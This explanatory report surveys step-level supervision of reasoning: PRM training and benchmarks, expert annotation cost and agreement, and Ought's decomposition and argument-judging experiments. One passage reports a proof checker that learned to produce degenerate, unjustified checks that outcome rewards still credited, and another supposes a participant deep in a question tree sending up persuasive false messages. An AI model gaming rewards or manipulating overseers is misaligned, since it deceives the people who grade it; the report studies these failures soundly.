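To train ThinkPRM, researchers had an existing reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it wasn't too long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 human labels, or roughly 1% of the 712,000 in PRM800K's training set. They used the labels only to choose which model-written checks ThinkPRM would imitate.

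For comparison, the team trained a classifier PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels. Both models were trained only on mathematics. ThinkPRM beat the classifier by 8 percentage points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). The classifier's accuracy on the physics questions fell substantially when it had 32 solutions to choose from, the same weakness OpenAI had found in its ORM.

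The two models also judge in different ways, so this comparison doesn't show that fewer labels are better. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved further on mathematics. More plausibly, the ability to judge physics and code came from the base model, and training mainly taught it to do the checking task properly. Before training, the base models often repeated themselves, ran out of space, or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution.

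The step labels still mattered. The team built a second training set by keeping any check that was right about the final answer, even if it was wrong about the intermediate steps. This set had 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 in the first, but produced a clearly worse PRM.

A weakness of written checks is that an early verdict can influence later ones. After ThinkPRM marked one step wrong, it became more likely to mark the following steps wrong too.

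This result is the more encouraging one for alignment research. If a model can already write a competent check of an argument, a few thousand careful expert labels might be enough to select the good checks. But this only works if the model sometimes gets the whole check right, which is harder to count on for research arguments than for competition problems.

### How rollouts label a step, and why they mislabel

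Most PRMs after PRM800K learned from rollouts instead of human labels. A step's score is the share of $K$ model-written continuations from that step that reach the known answer $a$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a]$$

Here $a_k$ is the final answer of the $k$-th continuation, and the indicator equals 1 when that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The program labels the step correct if $\hat{p}$ reaches a chosen threshold.

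Suppose the question is whether 221 is a prime number. It is not, because 221 = 13 × 17. A program runs eight continuations from each of two possible first steps, with a threshold of one half. (The counts are invented.)

| First step | Is the step true? | Continuations ending in "not prime" | Rollout label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "221 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11." | Yes | 2 of 8 | Incorrect |
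| "221 is divisible by 7." | No | 8 of 8 | Correct |

Both labels are wrong. The true statement gets a low score because the model usually stops testing divisors too early and declares 221 prime. A better model would go on to test 13 and might succeed eight times out of eight, so the label depends on which model continues the solution. The false statement gets a perfect score because it leads straight to the right answer for a bad reason. This is especially likely with a yes-or-no question, but it can happen with any question.

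Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise both objections in *ProcessBench* and measure how common the second problem is. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from four datasets and had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise find the first wrong step, if any, in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a mistake, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two datasets consist of olympiad-level problems.

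DeepMind's researchers argued in 2022 that a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to a right answer. These figures support that claim for easy problems but contradict it for hard ones. Labels made from rollouts rely on a right answer as evidence that the steps were sound, so they become less reliable as problems get harder.

### Human and automatic labels on harder mathematics

ProcessBench also tests PRMs. The PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without errors, so a PRM that approves everything scores zero.

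| Model | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

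The PRM trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd. It also did better than two other PRMs that roughly followed Math-Shepherd's recipe, which averaged 28.4 and 26.6. Part of the gap probably comes from the base models, since Zheng and colleagues started their PRM from a model specialised in mathematics and not all of the PRMs in the Math-Shepherd line started from one.

The Skywork PRM is a fairer comparison because it builds on the same family of mathematical models. It did slightly better on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad problems. This suggests that the choice of training data matters most on hard problems, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how Skywork obtained its labels.

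The PRM trained on human labels also declined, losing 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which the team only prompted, beat every PRM at every level. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1-mini, so step labels may have contributed to that result.

A more recent comparison also favours real step annotations over pseudo-labels, which a model infers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained several PRMs in the same set-up and tested them on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low. The paper's own method beat a conventionally supervised PRM by 9.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a later Qwen model, had the best overall score, which the paper attributes to its additional large-scale step supervision.

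But that supervision was largely automatic. Khalifa and colleagues describe the later Qwen model as trained on labels from model judges and rollouts. Its largest version scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels, though it is also about ten times larger. So Math-Shepherd's poor results don't show that automatic labels are poor in general. A model judge evaluates the step itself, whereas a rollout only tests whether the step leads to a correct answer, so adding a judge could correct some of the errors in the prime-number example. The later Qwen model still struggled outside mathematics, on the programming problems in Khalifa and colleagues' tests.

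### Automatic labels for science

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic labeling to biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Its dataset has 86,314 steps from 17,818 solutions in which a model could search the web or run scientific software. Labeling had two stages. A step failed the first if its code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds, or if its search returned nothing. Steps that passed went on to rollouts, where a model judge also assessed whether the solver had chosen a suitable tool and interpreted the output correctly.

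Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini, a general-purpose model, judged ordinary reasoning steps about as well as their PRM did, but was much worse at judging steps that used a tool. Their PRM can also judge a step without rerunning the software, which can take one to five minutes each time.

The rule about empty searches would be a bad one for research, because it counts a search that finds nothing as a mistake. A scientist who looks for earlier work and finds none has learned something, and may go ahead with an experiment as a result. *Metacognitive Steering* listed failed searches among the most valuable things its scientists recorded, so a PRM trained on labels like these would learn to penalise part of what a research record is meant to preserve. The team also took its 1,200 test solutions from the same dataset, so a high score on them mainly shows that the PRM reproduces the automatic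 labels.

Zhao and colleagues also used their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI did not do with PRM800K. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all fail, a reward based only on the final answer gives the model nothing to learn from, but step scores can still separate the better attempts from the worse. The team reports that step scores let its model improve beyond its earlier plateau.

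Earlier results were less favourable to step rewards. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which step rewards improved only slightly on outcome rewards. It attributes this to how developers define the step reward, which measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. That criticism applies to rollout labels more than to PRM800K, whose labelers judged the step itself. After the success of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, developers of open models put most of their effort into training on final answers that a program can check.

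### Proofs that experts have to read

Alignment research is more like writing proofs than solving problems with short answers, because a reader has to assess the whole argument. Pandit and colleagues built their benchmark, Hard2Verify, for solutions that have to be assessed this way. They took 80 recent problems from ten olympiads, most of them without a short answer to check, and had three leading models of 2025 write solutions. Experts then graded all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without properly justifying it.

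The largest Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error here. Several models that scored above 60 on ProcessBench scored below 20. The weaker models failed because they marked nearly every step correct. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7.

Newer models still had this trouble in 2026. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts assess 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then asked leading models to judge the same proofs and explain their verdicts. The strictest measure gives credit only if the verdict is correct and the explanation fits the experts' analysis. The best score on it was 65.1 out of 100, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models' average success at rejecting invalid proofs was 12.3 points lower on this measure than when only the verdict was scored, so they quite often rejected a bad proof for the wrong reason.

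Kong and colleagues also compared writing proofs with judging them, on 31 problems that appeared in both parts of their benchmark. Models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting bad ones, but they weren't reliably better judges overall. GPT-5.5, which wrote the best proofs, rejected many valid ones over conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. If research is similar, a model that produces good research arguments won't necessarily review them well, and a dataset would have to cover reviewing separately.

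### What an expert's label costs

Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes for each of its 1,860 steps and two and a half hours per solution. OpenAI's instructions had allowed about 30 seconds to verify a good step.

Much of the difference comes from quality control, because each solution went through three rounds of review after the first annotation. If all four passes took equally long, each reader spent about four minutes on a step, which is still eight times OpenAI's guideline. The annotators also had official solutions to compare against. An alignment researcher judging a new argument has no such reference, so may need more than 16 minutes per step.

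While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to find errors. This hurt both speed and quality, so the team gave them reference solutions. OpenAI had withheld reference solutions from its labelers.

### How far experts agree

ProcessBench assigned three annotators to each solution and added up to two more until three of them agreed. For faulty solutions, the first three annotators agreed on the first wrong step 66.7% of the time on grade-school problems but only 47.8% of the time on Omni-MATH. They agreed more often on correct solutions, but that rate also fell, from 95.9% to 80.1%.

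These percentages overstate agreement because they leave out solutions on which the annotators never agreed. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always for this reason. Counting those, the first three annotators were unanimous on a little under half of everything they labeled. A project that pays experts should therefore expect to pay for a lot of work it can't use.

There is one direct measurement of whether two people locate the error in the same place in university-level proofs, reported in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026). Two qualified mathematicians independently judged 180 model-written answers to textbook exercises, mostly proofs. They agreed on whether the answer was acceptable 89.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.771). When both rejected an answer, they named the same first wrong step 52.8% of the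 time, and steps at most one apart 76.9% of the time. In DeepMind's study of grade-school problems, annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time.

These numbers are uncertain because the sample was small, and the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from 43% to 62%. Some answers also had no marked steps, so a program split them at blank lines. An error that spans two paragraphs could therefore count as a disagreement. The caption above the results still explains how the figures "should be reported", which suggests the draft is unfinished.

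The pattern is still plausible. Suppose a proof uses a theorem in step 3 without checking its conditions, one of which fails, and step 5 draws a false conclusion as a result. One expert would mark step 3 and another step 5, though both understand what is wrong. Kong and colleagues ran into a related problem with first-error labels, because the first error in a proof is often trivial and the one that invalidates it comes later. They had experts read each proof to the end and mark "fatal" errors separately from "recoverable" ones.

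The same difficulty would arise more often with research arguments, because reviewers may disagree about which assumption was unreasonable. Experts can apparently agree fairly well on whether an argument holds up, even when they disagree about which step is wrong. A project that collects only step numbers will record many disagreements that a sentence of explanation would have resolved.

### Spending expert time on samples

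In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check only a sample of the labels. Three models gave a total of five verdicts on each model-written proof, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five agreed.

The team then grouped the proofs into slices by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote them, so the automatic verdicts within a slice were likely to go wrong in similar ways. People checked about 0.5% of a slice, then 1%, then 2.5%, with at least 30 proofs per slice. The automatic verdicts had to match the human ones at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. If a slice failed any round, the team discarded all of it.

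Yang and colleagues audited 30 slices, of which 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The audits took less than 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that checking all 20,904 training proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, so they claim a more than twelvefold saving in time.

That estimate allows only about three and a half minutes per proof, compared with two and a half hours in Hard2Verify. If each proof took as long as in Hard2Verify, the real saving could be much larger. But Yang and colleagues collected only a single verdict per proof, not step labels as Hard2Verify did. If experts often disagree about which exact step is wrong, a slice of step labels would also be less likely to reach 90% agreement.

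Requiring five matching verdicts removes the proofs that are hard for models to judge, where a human label would add the most. A mistake that all three models share will also go undetected unless it is common enough to show up in the audit.

Training on the labels made the models better judges of proofs. On the team's own test set of 238 proofs, which people had labeled twice, the largest ProofVerifier model got 82.4% right, up from 72.5% before training. The smallest model improved from 71.6% to 76.8%, and it also gained between five and eight points on two test sets from other groups.

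Training on verdicts alone had a familiar weakness of outcome supervision. Even a random verdict is right about half the time, so the model was sometimes rewarded for a nonsensical check. It began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself and give verdicts with little justification. Without filtering, its performance often collapsed within five to ten training steps, so the team added a second model to reject these checks.

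Kong and colleagues collected more from each expert. Besides the verdict, their experts wrote an analysis, located the errors and suggested corrections. About 2,000 such annotations went into training a proof checker, which the team tested on 94 proofs it had held back:

| Version of the checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict and a matching analysis | 69.0 |
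| With more expert annotations, mostly of faulty proofs | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 79.1 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it | 82.1 |

Rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict added 2.6 points, which could be chance with only 94 proofs. The repaired proofs made the largest difference. The team had the models that wrote the faulty proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections, then kept about 1,200 revised proofs that passed a check by stronger models. These gave the checker examples of sound proofs, which it had been rejecting too often.

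That gain comes partly from a better balance of good and bad examples, and the team might have found sound proofs another way. But the team could make the repairs only because the experts had written down how to fix each mistake.

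## Mosaic and Relay: recording how people divide a problem

PRM800K and the datasets that followed it record people's judgments of reasoning that a model wrote. In 2018 Ought ran experiments in which people did the reasoning themselves, a small piece at a time, and software saved each piece. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports about 100 participant-hours, split evenly between two web apps, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, people broke a question into a tree of subquestions. In Relay, they took turns working on a programming problem and passed on their notes.

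### How Mosaic works

A Mosaic participant sees one *workspace*, which holds a single question. They can answer it or ask subquestions, and each subquestion becomes a new workspace that the software can give to someone else. That person sees the subquestion but not the question it came from or the rest of the tree of questions. Answers go back up the tree until someone can answer the original question.

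Suppose, as an invented example, that the top question is why a story's author mentions a stopped clock. The first participant might ask what we learn about the family from the paragraph about the clock, and attach a pointer to that paragraph, which the next person can open. The second participant reads the paragraph and replies that the family has bought nothing new since the father died. With that reply, someone can choose "to show that the family lives in the past" from the list of possible answers, though nobody has read the whole story.

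This tests factored cognition only if nobody can do most of the work in one workspace, so Ought added limits. Each workspace had a time budget, which a participant could spend there or pass on to subquestions. In most sessions people had about 90 seconds per workspace. Ought came to think that the rush made problems harder than necessary, and became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words) each of input and output. People can then think for as long as they like, but only about a small amount of text.

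Ought also introduced oracles, participants with full background information and no limits. Some subquestions are so easy to split further that watching people do it teaches the experimenters little. An oracle answers these directly, and the other participants work on the subquestions where decomposition might fail. This saves time, but the record doesn't include the steps behind the oracle's answers.

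### What a decomposed question cost

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, about one a week, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

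One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. With Mosaic it took at least one to two hours, which is about twelve times as long if the 5-minute questions took one hour and the 10-minute questions took two. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, so the true ratio could be higher.

The overhead could also be higher, because Ought doesn't say whether it counted clock time or everyone's combined time. In the second session, 7 to 10 people worked on five questions for an hour, or 84 to 120 minutes of labor per question, which would fit a count of combined time. If Ought meant clock time, and each question had the same share of people as in that session, the labor overhead would be about 17 to 24 times.

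This ratio is a poor guide to the effort an alignment researcher would need to write out a decomposition of their own work. It compares a group of beginners working in isolation with one person who answers the question directly. Earlier in 2018, Ought had planned a more useful comparison, between people who each see one piece and a single person who does the entire breakdown. That would separate the effort added by isolation from the effort of writing down subquestions. A researcher recording their own decomposition only has to write down the subquestions, which probably adds much less effort than isolation does.

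Some of the overhead came from inexperience. For example, participants had not settled whether to use leftover time or hand it back. Ought concluded that it wanted a fairly stable group of people who could get better at decomposing questions together. The update's author thought these participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The author also suspected that reading questions hadn't yet reached the hard part.

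### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Relay kept a time limit but dropped the tree, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide a problem without having to use subquestions. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, along with a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website can check.

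One simple example is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players need some mathematics to find a method and then a working program to apply it. Goldhaber and Evans write in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the problems would take one of their players 20 to 90 minutes alone.

They report 103 volunteers, 40 problems and 48 hours of work. Ought's first account lists 98 volunteers, who made 281 attempts in about 47 hours. In both accounts, the volunteers solved only four problems.

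Most of the 40 problems never had a fair chance, so solving only four is not a clear failure. The 281 attempts average about 70 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. But fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts, so they got at most 40 minutes each, and many of these would have gone unsolved even if the relay had wasted no time. Some of the volunteers also couldn't have solved the problems on their own. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that Relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone, since they made no rigorous comparison.

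Their examples are more informative than the totals:

| Problem | Attempts or players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, but off by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved |

The last of these used nearly seven hours. The players made substantial progress but never corrected one faulty line of code. The program kept track of which digits a number contained, and this line marked the number's first digit as absent. The problem and the code had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

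Tasks differ in how much of the whole problem a person has to understand. A player recalled one problem about prime numbers where the next step in the notes was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. Finding a bug usually requires understanding both the problem and the program, and the same player said that this work didn't split well. Much of alignment research is like debugging. To work out why an experiment gave a strange result, someone may have to keep the hypothesis, the data and the code in mind together.

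The notes also became a burden. Players sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. Some groups responded by spending turns cleaning up the notes, or by crossing out and labeling old entries so the next person could skip them. Players usually needed several attempts to understand that they should leave the next person in a better position instead of getting as far as possible themselves.

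### What the experiments left behind

Mosaic's records are trees of questions and answers. They could show a model which subquestions a person asked after seeing a small amount of text. This is close to the narrow training data Ought wanted. The records contain little about why the person chose those subquestions, and people had no time to explain in 90 seconds.

Relay's notes are closer to a thought record, at least in the long chains. Players wrote down what they had tried and what they would do next, which finished papers usually leave out. They did this without being told to record their thinking, because someone else had to continue the work.

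Both the player and Goldhaber, who led the project, compared Relay to returning to one's own work after a break. The player said it had changed how they document their projects. This suggests that researchers could record their work with fairly little effort by ending each session with notes good enough for a stranger to continue from. They would benefit from those notes themselves. The notes would still be tidier than the researchers' thinking, because people write such notes after deciding what matters.

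Ought shared only samples of its records: five trees from its second Mosaic session and step-by-step views of three Relay problems. It doesn't report training a model on the records from either app. It planned to move later experiments towards finer decompositions, more like the ones it would use as training data.

Ought called the work exploratory because its immediate purpose was to improve the apps, the choice of questions and the participants' strategies. It didn't expect these runs to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition from Relay, because the failures could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

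### Larger trees and the first trained models

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them choose between answers experts had supplied. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts can already produce good answers, decomposition doesn't need to reproduce their skill, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A demonstration also shows a model what to do without showing how bad each departure from it is, whereas a judgment can serve as a reward. Another reason came from the experiments, where breaking down any interesting task required an extremely large tree.

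Choosing between answers also led to large trees. In the new game, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge questioned the experts, and each question started another round with a new judge. One tree, which Ought calls an extreme case, ran for over two months without an answer to its top-level question, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made trees easier to finish but recorded less of each one.

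Careless mistakes also make large trees unreliable. Suppose a result depends on 42 answers, each with an independent 98% chance of being right (an invented figure). The chance that all 42 are right is only 43%. If three people answer each question and the majority answer is used, the chance rises to about 95%, but this takes three times as many answers. Ought began looking into this kind of voting because of such mistakes.

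Participants found tricks that suited the rules of the game or the music reviews, rather than the good strategies Ought had hoped would emerge from play. Ought therefore decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them in smaller pieces. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* describes a later experiment in which people judged short arguments about movie reviews.

Ought did train models on decompositions from other sources. It used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in a system that split web questions into subquestions, searched Google for each answer and combined the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought also collected its own examples of how people estimate quantities. One of them asks for the number of cells in an adult frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis*:

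- **First subquestion:** the volume of the frog
- **Second subquestion:** the volume of one of its cells
- **Combination:** the first answer divided by the second

GPT-2 could learn to split questions only once the data had a rigid format like this one, and its predictions still matched the human steps just 15% of the time on examples it had not trained on. This measure is strict, because a model that divided the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would not match, even though that is a good plan.

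Ought also used small samples to estimate how much data it would need. Earlier work by other researchers had found that a model's error on new examples, $L$, tends to fall as a power of the number of training examples, $D$:

$$L(D) = c\,D^{-\alpha}, \qquad k = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task, and $k$ is how many times as much data it takes to halve the error. If $k$ is 10, cutting the error to a quarter takes 100 times as much data. Ought estimated $k$ for several kinds of estimation question and used the results to help choose its format. An alignment project could do the same with a few hundred examples before paying for thousands, though lower error in predicting what researchers write doesn't guarantee better research.

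### Wentworth's criticism

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised plans that rely on splitting hard problems among many people, or among models that imitate people. He argued that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected Ought's experiments to fail. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, not his considered view.

Companies and bureaucracies already divide up thinking, and in his view they do it badly even when nearly everyone means well. Coordination and good interfaces between pieces of work are scarce. He gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law will usually produce a better contract than the two of them together. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he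 sees no good general solution.

Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, such as production-line work. He objected that an alignment plan built on decomposition has to divide nearly every problem that comes up, and that a single subproblem that won't divide can ruin the result. He also cited a Relay participant who told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem. The participant's report is second-hand. The published account also describes messy notes, but it includes Prize Strings, where players did build on each other's work.

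An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten whose members constantly explained things to each other, because changing an algorithm might be the best way to solve a problem with a laser. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely at the same project.

Several people replied that a tree of models would differ from a company, because employees' different interests distort what they tell each other, while copies of one model might have the same interests. Wentworth answered that even groups with shared goals struggle to work out who needs what, as he had seen at startups of about 20 people. A better reply is that designers could develop an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, which would be far too expensive with human staff. Wentworth accepted this, but said that any plan relying on such a procedure should make it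 central and test it on people now.

The replies also disputed how much the human experiments can show. Christiano's method repeatedly trains a model to imitate a group of its own copies. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds would approximate a tree of about $2^{100}$ workers, so experiments with a few dozen volunteers tell us little about it. One person who made this argument had never expected a small group with little time to solve hard textbook exercises. They had also predicted, before anyone played Relay, that ten-minute turns would make one hard problem take more than 50 times as long. They thought Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety but failure would not show that the approach was hopeless.

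Wentworth was unconvinced, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that someone deep in the tree might ignore their question and send up an urgent-sounding message instead. The messages that reached the top would be those that people found hardest to resist, whether or not they were true, and a larger tree would produce more of them.

The reply about size is a reasonable defence of automated trees, and small experiments can't settle that dispute. But it doesn't help a project that collects records from people, because the trees people produce will be small. Such a project would do better to record how good researchers divide their own problems while they can see all the context.

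### Letting a language model do the pieces

Ought's later work moved in this direction, although its purpose was to build a product. It developed Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers, using a language model to do the small pieces of work. A person still designs the decomposition, but writes it once as a program that the software can run on every paper.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for improving such programs. A developer starts with a very simple decomposition, runs it on papers for which people have already written the correct answers, and looks at the failures. A tool called ICE displays all the model's inputs and outputs at each step, so the developer can find the step that went wrong. The developer then splits that step further, gives it more context or rewrites its instructions, and runs the program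 again.

Most of the tasks concerned randomised trials, which assign people by chance to groups called arms that receive different treatments. The baseline ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had the model answer from the top one. These are the results on papers held back for testing:

| Task | Answers tested | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
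| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large improvements, though the second row is a rise from only 5 correct answers to 13. The last row is the best evidence that the method generalizes. The team developed it on medical trials, and it also worked on papers from another field after they replaced the worked examples with ones from that field.

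The placebo task shows how little a human plan can contribute. The researchers noticed when reading papers that most clearly describe the arms and that one arm is usually the placebo. They wrote this reasoning into the program, which listed the arms, described each one, and then checked whether any was a placebo. They also added a cruder method that queried the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. ICE showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the cruder method. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo arm, it also flagged that participants might have known which arm they were in, so its verdict was unclear.

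An even simpler program, which only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", scored 94% on the yes-or-no question. It scored only 10% on describing the placebo, so decomposition was more useful on the harder task.

On the other tasks, one improvement came from a better way to choose paragraphs and another from worked examples. For each example, an expert supplied a question, a passage that answered it and the answer they would write. The expert didn't need to know anything about language models. Adding these examples raised accuracy on the language-processing papers from 55% to 69%, mainly by showing the model what a good answer looked like, for instance that it should include the numbers. Some extra steps lowered accuracy. When the team added a step that reconsidered the chosen paragraphs together, accuracy on questions about how well participants kept to the treatment fell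 from 61% to 54%.

Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, make better use of long papers. It did poorly when they filled its prompt with the paper. A model that reads long documents reliably would gain less from the same programs. But the answers to subquestions also have to be combined correctly. The team cites a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, in which models got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. A decomposition record should therefore include how the person combined the answers.

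The method also needs correct answers, because the developer uses them to find the step that failed. Alignment researchers could write such answers for narrow tasks, such as extracting what an experiment measured, but not for open research questions.

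## Ought's test of judging arguments one step at a time

Dividing an argument into steps is useful for supervision only if people can check the steps. In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five colleagues. It tested whether people who each see a single step can together tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Sometimes they could, but the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

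### What the judges saw

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. The same expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false. The case was a tree with the claim at the root, subclaims supporting the claim, and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

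Each judge saw one step, which consisted of a claim, its direct support, and the rebuttals to it. Ought asked some judges how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others how likely a subclaim was given its quotations. Judges replied with a credence (a probability from 0% to 100%) and a written explanation. A typical step came with only 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttals, while a whole review might be 5,000 characters long.

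Every tree came in three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 put subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The depth-2 versions contained 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree. Judges made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

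Ought released the trees, the credences and the explanations. The dataset is small, but the explanations are an advantage over PRM800K, whose labelers had nowhere to say why they rejected a step. Ought doesn't report how long the judgments took or what they cost.

### How one weak step sinks a tree

Ought decided whether each step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of the step's credences with a threshold. A tree passed only if every step passed, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link" scoring.

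Suppose the claim about gender relations has two subclaims, which makes three steps, and four judges rate each step. (The credences are invented.)

| Step | Credences | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the subclaims support the root claim? | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Do the quotations support subclaim 1? | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Do the quotations support subclaim 2? | 20, 40, 70, 85 | 35 | 55 |

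At a threshold of 50%, the third step fails if the 25th percentile of the judges' answers is used, so the whole claim counts as false. If the median of the same answers is used instead, every step passes and the claim counts as true.

A low percentile gives more weight to the doubters. Ought wanted this because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

Taking a simple majority vote on each step can also approve an argument that most judges consider unsound. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) describes the "discursive dilemma", in which majority votes on related questions contradict each other although every voter is consistent. Suppose three judges assess an argument with two steps. One judge rejects only the first step, another rejects only the second, and the third accepts both. Each step passes by two votes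 to one, but two of the three judges would reject the whole argument.

### Results

When the judges saw only the claims, they did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. So they couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge, and any success at greater depth had to come from the arguments.

Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. The first row below shows the best setting for depth 2, and the other rows show how much the results depend on the setting. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the rates Ought reports.

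| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. The best setting got nine more trees right than that, and the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold got only four more, a difference that could easily be luck. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, so the best setting's accuracy of 0.69 would probably be lower on a new set of trees.

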